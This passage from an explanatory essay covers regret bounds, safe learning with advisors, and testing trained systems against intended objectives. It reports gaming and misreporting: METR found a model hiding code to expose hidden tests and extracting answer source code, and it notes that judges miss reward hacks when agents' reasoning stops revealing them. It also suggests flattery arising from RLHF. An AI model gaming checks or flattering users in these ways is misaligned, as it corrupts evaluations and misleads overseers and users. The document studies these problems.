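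Kosoy warns that algorithms with sublinear regret in this weaker sense over sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. For example, if the robot picks a valve at random in 1% of rounds, its chance of avoiding the fatal one for 1,000 rounds is $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7%. This risk may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or on a spacecraft.

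*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) divides the known solutions into three groups: assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the agent enough knowledge in advance to avoid disaster, and letting it ask for help.

### Delegating risky actions to an advisor

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand individual decisions to an advisor, such as a human operator. The advisor then acts, and the agent sees both the action and its result. Kosoy requires the advisor to be "$\epsilon$-sane", which means that

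- the advisor never takes an action that sacrifices long-run value, and so never enters a trap, and
- in every state, the advisor takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

Such an advisor can still perform badly. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor who picks at random is $\epsilon$-sane for a small enough $\epsilon$. Delegating every decision could therefore cause linear regret, so the agent has to learn to do better than its advisor.

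The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses. Each one specifies both how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor chooses actions.

1. At regular intervals, it chooses a hypothesis and a policy by posterior sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis that remains. If so, the agent acts.
3. If not, it delegates and updates its beliefs using what the advisor does.
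4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

The check in step 2 works because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. If the true hypothesis is among those remaining, any action that passes the check under all of them is safe.

In the valve example, a sane advisor always opens $a$ in world 1 and always opens $b$ in world 2. If the robot draws world 1, it plans to open $a$. The advisor would never do that in world 2, so the robot delegates to the advisor, who opens the harmless valve. This rules out the other world, and the robot needs no more help.

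The number of delegations stays small because the agent delegates only when its remaining hypotheses disagree about the advisor. Each delegation therefore tells it something on average, and its initial uncertainty is only $\ln N$. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, gives an explicit limit for an earlier version of the method:

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\ln\!\big(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}\big)}.$$

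With ten hypotheses, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the limit is about 6,060 delegations. It doesn't cover runs in which the agent discards the true hypothesis, which happens in at most 9% of cases on average.

In the 2019 version, the agent's regret per step is at most

$$C\left[N^6\ln N\left(\frac1\epsilon+A\right)(\bar t+1)(1-\gamma)\right]^{1/4}$$

for $\gamma$ close enough to 1. Here $C$ is a constant, $A$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how much a non-fatal mistake can cost. Over a horizon of about $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, total regret is of order $T^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $T^{1/4}$. The designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

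The bound is informative only over long horizons. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, two actions, $\bar t = 10$ and $C = 1$, the bound on regret per step falls to 0.1 after about 59 million steps if there are two hypotheses, and after about 3 trillion steps if there are ten.

In a variant that Kosoy calls delegative inverse reinforcement learning, only the advisor sees the reward, so the agent has to infer from the advisor's actions what is worth doing. Kosoy reports a bound of order $T^{2/3}$ for this variant, assuming the advisor is more likely to take the optimal action than any other. This assumption is much stronger than sanity. It fails, for example, if a teacher knows that explaining the method works best but usually gives pupils the finished answer to save time. The homework service would then wrongly infer that giving the answer is better.

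### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. The payoff in each round is the probability of getting through it safely, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. This is stricter than keeping the average risk low. An agent that is 99.99% safe in each of 10,000 rounds has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

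The agent never observes payoffs, but it can ask a mentor what they would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and it should tend to zero while the agent asks for help less and less often.

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ the mentor's action there. The paper assumes that for some constant $L$,

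$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Doing what the mentor would do in a similar situation is nearly as good as doing what the mentor would do in the current one.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of requests is sublinear, worst-case regret tends to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections and chooses the safe action in each independently. For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections on a line of length 1, two actions, $L = 1$ and a million rounds. An agent that asks 1,000 times knows nothing about at least 90% of the sections, so it errs in about 45% of rounds. Each error carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving every round is about 1 in 77,000.

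Regret can tend to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The exact condition limits either the complexity of the class alone, or its complexity in a weaker sense together with how predictably an adversary can choose the situations. The algorithm predicts the mentor's action with a standard learning method, which keeps the number of errors small. To limit the harm from each error, it asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take the predicted action.

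The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this approach to MDPs with infinitely many states, where the agent must also earn a high reward. Regret compares complete runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so if the agent enters a trap, its regret includes all the reward it loses afterwards. If $n$ numbers describe each state, both regret and the number of requests for help over $T$ rounds are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this expression is about 32,000 when $n = 1$ and 534,000 when $n = 10$.

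The agent in this theorem never observes rewards, and its behaviour depends only on the environment and the mentor. The regret bound therefore holds simultaneously for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including the true reward. Unlike in the theorems about UCB1 and UCBVI, no reward function generates the feedback, so nobody has to write down the true reward. However, the bound only measures regret relative to the mentor. If the mentor always gave pupils the finished answer, the agent would do the same and have no regret by this measure.

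| | Kosoy (2019) | Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent observes the reward | yes | no | no |
| Benchmark | best policy | mentor | mentor |
| Helper must be | safe, and sometimes optimal | from a learnable class | from a learnable class |
| Environment | one of finitely many finite MDPs | unlimited situations, chosen by an adversary | MDP with infinitely many states |
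| Regret | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Requests for help | $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

(The rates leave out logarithmic factors. The 2024 regret is a difference between two probabilities, so it has to shrink towards zero.)

Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor and needs much less help, but it must observe the reward and start with a short list of hypotheses that includes the true one. The agents in the other two papers need no such list, but they must reliably judge whether a situation is unfamiliar, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem.

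If no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to decline to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that chooses between abstaining, for a reward of 0, and following a baseline policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The baseline's reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between situations. If it earned 0.5 in one situation and $L = 2$, it must earn at least −1.5 at a distance of 1, so the agent can lose at most 1.5 by trying it there. Far from all earlier experience, this bound is too loose to be useful, and the agent abstains.

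### When the agent can change a person's preferences

So far, the true reward has been fixed, even when nobody could write it down. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change what a person wants. In one example, a system decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob values seeing them at −100, but he values it at +100 if the system showed him some the day before. He returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing.

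Carroll and colleagues compare optimal policies, but the example also applies to regret. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0 and the system runs for ten days. We can judge all ten days by Bob's initial reward function, each day by his reward function that day, or all ten by his final one.

| Policy | Regret, initial reward | Regret, current reward | Regret, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never influence Bob | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
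| Influence him every day | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence him on the last day only | 100 | 900 | 900 |

For instance, influencing Bob every day earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 under his current reward and 1,000 under his final reward. The policies rank in a different order in each column. Leaving Bob alone is best under the initial reward, second best under the current reward, and worst under the final reward.

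If the state of the MDP included Bob's state of mind, the current reward would be an ordinary reward function, and standard regret theorems could apply to it. But an algorithm with sublinear regret on that reward would learn to make Bob a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues point out that including his state of mind does not settle whether anyone should optimise the current reward.

Common training methods differ in which reward they optimise when a person's reward function changes. A recommender that learns from clicks optimises the current reward, because its feedback comes from people as they are at that moment. A system that first learns a person's reward function and then optimises it uses the initial reward. Standard RLHF is closer to optimising the final reward, because annotators judge a response after it has affected them. This may help explain why language models flatter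 users.

Optimising the initial reward can also do harm, although it looks safest in Bob's case. Derek, for example, wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. Under his initial reward, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then values each further step at −10. Likewise, if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the initial reward favours keeping him one, even if his views would otherwise change.

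Changing the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Influencing Bob for $H$ days earns $100(H-2)$ under his current reward, so it is worthwhile only if the system plans at least three days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a class of problems with a single, permanent change of preferences. If the change makes a higher average reward possible, every optimal policy causes it once the horizon is long enough. But a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

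The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition. A designer who wants to bound true regret here first has to decide which of Bob's preferences count.

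### When the agent can corrupt its reward signal

An agent can also interfere with the signal that reports its reward. Kosoy's 2017 paper includes corrupt states, in which neither the reward signal nor the advisor is reliable. The regret bound remains of order $T^{3/4}$ if the advisor never moves from a reliable state to a corrupt one, some nearly optimal action always keeps the agent in reliable states, and any two hypotheses agree on the reward of every state they both treat as reliable. The household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower would stay out of the shower if its advisor never went in.

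*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes a method that works without an advisor. When a new experience has an unexpected reward, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and rejects the experience if including it lowers the score. If each score is within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's true return, accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with rejecting it.

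In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. However, the agent needs initial data without reward hacking, or it cannot recognise hacking later. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected these data in modified environments that offered no opportunity to hack. The $2\varepsilon$ limit applies to each accepted experience separately, so losses could add up over training.

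### Regret bounds as a standard for aligned agents

Kosoy uses regret to make precise what it means for an agent to learn its environment. This suggests a formal standard under which an aligned agent has sublinear true regret in every environment of a broad class, even if the environment contains traps and the agent has only one attempt. The standard counts harm during learning as well as the quality of the final policy. Because of the trap argument, no agent can meet it without prior knowledge. Kosoy argues that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do, and that letting a human take part in learning is an attractive way to transfer it, since much of it is intuitive and hard to formalise.

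One objection is that nobody knows the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Under those conditions, very low regret on a written objective would be a warning sign. The paper finds that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

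Kosoy's work partly addresses this. In the variant with a hidden reward, the designer doesn't have to write the reward down, and her later work on imperceptible rewards covers agents that must experiment to find out how well they are doing. But these results replace knowledge of the reward with other assumptions, such as that the advisor usually acts optimally.

Another objection is that regret uses the wrong benchmark, the best possible return. Marklund and colleagues prefer to compare an agent with the outcome of not deploying it. To show how serious a loss is, they add a second reference point called orthogonal value, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. Suppose that not deploying the agent is worth 100, the orthogonal value is 0 and the best possible return is 200. An agent that earns 95 has a regret of 105 and has lost 5% of the difference between the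 two reference points, as a robot might by knocking over a vase. An agent that earns 10 has a regret of 190, less than twice as much, but has lost 90% of the difference.

The assumptions about advisors may be the most serious difficulty. Kosoy weakened the requirement from an advisor who usually acts optimally to one who is merely sane, but called even this "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". She ultimately wants to use AI to prevent catastrophes, but the formalism is unsuitable for that purpose because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe. She planned to relax the assumptions in later work.

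The algorithms also require a lot of computation and data. Kosoy's agent must update its belief in every hypothesis, and because of the factor $N^6$, doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies the horizon needed for a given bound by more than 64. She analyzes only finite problems and leaves bounds in terms of the number of states and actions, which she expects are possible, to future work. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues need no prior over environments, but they keep a weight for each policy on a list that approximates the mentor's class. The 2024 paper's upper bound on the length of this list is about $10^{28}$ policies when situations are described by a single number, the class has complexity 5 and there are a million rounds.

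## How to test a trained system against the objective that was meant

The regret bounds so far don't cover the large neural networks that developers train by policy gradient. UCB1 tries every action at least once, which is impossible when each action is a response of 100 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, because there are about $10^{470}$ such responses. UCBVI adds a bonus for poorly explored actions, whereas policy gradient samples from the current policy and may never produce a response that the policy makes very unlikely. The bounds for human comparisons require the learner's class of models to contain the reward or the best policy, and nobody knows how to verify this for a neural network. Many bounds also assume that the algorithm finds the best policy in its class, but it is unknown how close gradient training gets to that policy.

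The basic conversion from proxy regret to true regret applies to any agent, but for a language model both the proxy regret and the proxy's largest error are unknown.

Developers therefore measure the system and report a score, which is its average over a sample of tasks under one scoring rule. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 95%, an average over 500 independent pass-or-fail tasks is within 0.061 of the average over all tasks of that kind. This guarantee accounts for chance variation in which tasks were sampled. It doesn't cover other kinds of task or a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing, and it doesn't show how far the system falls short of the best policy.

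### A test procedure

A tester can still check whether training on a proxy has improved the true objective. The homework service illustrates the steps.

1. Name the training reward exactly, including any penalties. Here it is a click on "helpful", and calling it "pupil satisfaction" would already assume part of the answer.
2. Obtain a second measure that is closer to the true objective. It will usually cost too much to use in training. The service could give a sample of pupils a similar problem a week later. The system must never train on this measure.
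3. Fix a baseline policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, and run it on the same tasks.
4. Record both measures at several levels of optimisation, for instance at successive checkpoints or for increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling. Comparing only the first and last policies can miss a peak in between.
5. Where the two measures part, read what the system actually did. If clicks rise while fewer pupils solve the later problem, the service may be giving away answers, or the later problems may have become harder.

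Suppose the baseline is the earlier reference policy, which gives the finished answer half the time. If training continues until the service always gives the finished answer, clicks rise from 0.685 to 0.80 per question, but the share of pupils who can solve a similar problem falls from 0.39 to 0.20.

The second measure must come from an independent source. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested six automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes. On the 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were correct, and the detectors found 81.7% of the hacking. The researchers counted any other episode as hacking if at least three detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular, so results on the larger sample can't confirm that the detectors work.

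### How errors in the second measure limit the conclusion

Random error is the easier kind to handle. With 1,000 pupils tested under each policy, the difference between two success rates near 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance could explain a fall of 0.02 but is very unlikely to explain one of 0.10.

For systematic error, let $b_0$ be the amount by which the second measure overrates the baseline and $b_1$ the amount by which it overrates the trained policy. Then

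$$\text{measured change} = \text{true change} + (b_1 - b_0).$$

An error that is the same for both policies cancels when the policies are compared, but one that grows with optimisation can hide the harm completely. Suppose the later problem is so similar to the original that 60% of pupils given the finished answer can solve it from memory, although only 20% have learned the method. The measured success rate then rises from 0.59 to 0.60 during training, while the true rate falls from 0.39 to 0.20.

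The same thing can happen when a language model acts as the judge. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports error rates for such judges on Terminal-Wrench, a set of recorded coding-agent runs. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the judges catch 62% of hacks if they can read the agent's reasoning and 44% if they see only its actions. Suppose that hacking increases from 10% to 15% of runs, but the agent's written reasoning stops revealing it, so detection falls from 62% to 44%. The share of flagged runs rises only from 10.7% to 10.9%. A tester who corrected for errors using the 62% detection rate would estimate that 10.3% of runs contain hacks.

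Belenky and colleagues trained a much cheaper detector that catches 83% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate, but only 9% when they remove the reasoning from its input. The agents in these hacked runs were told to hack, and a language model later rewrote their messages to remove references to those instructions, so detection rates for spontaneous hacking could differ.

If the second measure falls by more than its possible error, that is good evidence of reward hacking. If it does not fall, the tester can conclude only that any harm is smaller than the error, on these tasks and up to this level of optimisation. Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the second measure turns that measure into a proxy, and the optimiser's curse makes the chosen checkpoint's score too high. The final figure should therefore come from fresh data.

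### Measuring overoptimisation with a known true reward

Collecting human judgements at every level of optimisation is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies. They could track both rewards throughout optimisation because the gold model could score any response.

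Proxy reward kept rising, while gold reward rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. These curves fit the gain in gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Setting each curve's derivative to zero shows that the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The reward falls back to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

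For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ grows slowly with $n$. If gold reward peaked at $n = 100$, it would return to its starting level only at about $n = 5$ million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it still fit up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxy models allowed a higher peak in gold reward. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size made little difference to overoptimisation, although the researchers compared only two sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier, but the researchers suspected this result depends on the training settings.

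The fall in gold reward suggests that the proxy's errors are not just independent, normally distributed noise. If they were, and gold reward were also normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy reward would always raise expected gold reward, though by less than the increase in proxy reward. If the noise and gold reward had equal variances, for example, each extra unit of proxy reward would raise expected gold reward by half a unit. Gao and colleagues think the decline occurs mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the same explanation for reward hacking in current language models.

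These curves measure the gain over the initial policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead considers the gap in gold reward between a model optimised for the gold reward and one optimised for the proxy. That gap is a form of true regret, and a tester can calculate it only if they have a gold reward to optimise.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the design to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of gold reward. The reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

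Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. They prove that in a simplified model, no method can raise expected gold reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold reward, $K$ is the KL divergence from the base policy, and $p$ is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. In the model, the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, the limit is about 3.6 standard deviations, however far the policy moves. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, so it could apply to a neural network. It limits the gain but doesn't rule out a loss.

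To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. A curve based on $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%. Under either logarithmic curve, the returns from more data diminish quickly. This 500-fold increase in $M$ raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

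The researchers reweighted sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning and haven't yet tested the result with a training run or with human preferences. Gold models also leave out errors in human labels. Gao and colleagues point out that labelers may pick a response that only appears to do what they want, so even a reward model that matches their labels perfectly can differ from the true reward.

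Researchers can also build the gap between proxy and true reward into the task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes one such coding environment, where three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had hack rates of 45% to 50% at the end of training. There, visible hacking appeared only in models that could also show some understanding of how to exploit the evaluator when probed directly. This suggests that testers should question a model about its evaluator as well as count its hacks.

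### One set of runs under different scoring rules

Nobody has a gold reward for a commercial model, so the tester has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to do this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

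METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon from these runs in three ways.

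| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's behaviour is identical in all three rows, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The confidence intervals measure random error under each rule, not whether the rule is right. If the aim is software that meets the user's actual request, cheating should count as failure. Even then, any cheating that METR didn't detect counts as success. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

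METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI. OpenAI had to review and approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advises against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### A benchmark that rejects correct solutions

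A flawed scoring rule can also make a system look worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. The benchmark may differ from the training goal, but it also relies on a proxy, since passing the tests stands in for solving the problem.

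The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that at least 59.4% of these problems had flaws that could make correct solutions fail:

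- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed these and solved all the others would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best published score at the time.

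The benchmark's errors can also raise scores. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which indicates that their training data included those problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not specify. Rejected correct solutions lower the score and remembered solutions raise it, so the score alone gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on a model's ability.

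OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks also.

### Engagement and what users want

Engineers can examine a rejected program and decide whether it works. Testing a recommender is harder because its usual data record what people choose, which may not be what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform relying on such data can make its users worse off even if it is trying to help them.

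In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user views items one after another. The user's reflective side gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability $q$. For each item viewed, the user gives up a value of $W$ by not doing something else. The user's impulsive side automatically goes on to the next item with probability $p$, even after the reflective side has had enough. They call $p$ the content's moreishness.

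The reflective side wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each brings a net value of $\bar v - W$. After that, the impulsive side adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs $W$. If the user visits at all, expected utility and session length are therefore

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The user stays away if the utility would be negative. Here utility is the true reward and session length is the proxy.

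Suppose $\bar v = 1.5$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0$. Sessions then last 5 items on average and have a utility of 2.5. The platform can lengthen them by offering content that stays interesting for longer (a higher $q$) or content that is more moreish (a higher $p$).

| Average session length | Utility if $q$ rises | Utility if $p$ rises |
|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 items | 3.0 | 1.5 |
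| 7 items | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 7.5 items | 3.75 | 0 |

Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform cannot use it to determine which column it is in, however much data it collects. If only $p$ can change, the platform maximises session length by raising $p$ until the user's utility reaches zero. If the content becomes slightly more moreish than that, the user abruptly stops visiting. The platform therefore cannot detect the problem from engagement data until the user has already lost the entire benefit.

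Engagement and utility can also rise together at first. Suppose content is more valuable the more moreish it is, with $\bar v = 1.5 + p$. As $p$ rises from 0 to about 0.55, average session length grows from 5 to 6.2 items and utility grows from 2.5 to about 4.0. As $p$ rises further, utility falls, reaching zero when sessions average about 11.9 items. A platform that checked its users' welfare only once, early on, would conclude that engagement is a good proxy for it.

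Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the user's actual preferences, whereas Bob's case left open whose preferences count. In practice, researchers usually ask users directly. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test of Twitter's feed that compared posts chosen for engagement with the most recent posts. The engagement ranking showed more emotionally charged and hostile content, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

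Northwestern University (2026) reports a longer experiment with about 20 million posts over two months. Researchers compared a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, and a feed that reduced the influence of extreme users and toxic posts. They also surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. Weekly surveys can reveal harm that session length doesn't show, although people may misjudge how a feed affects them.
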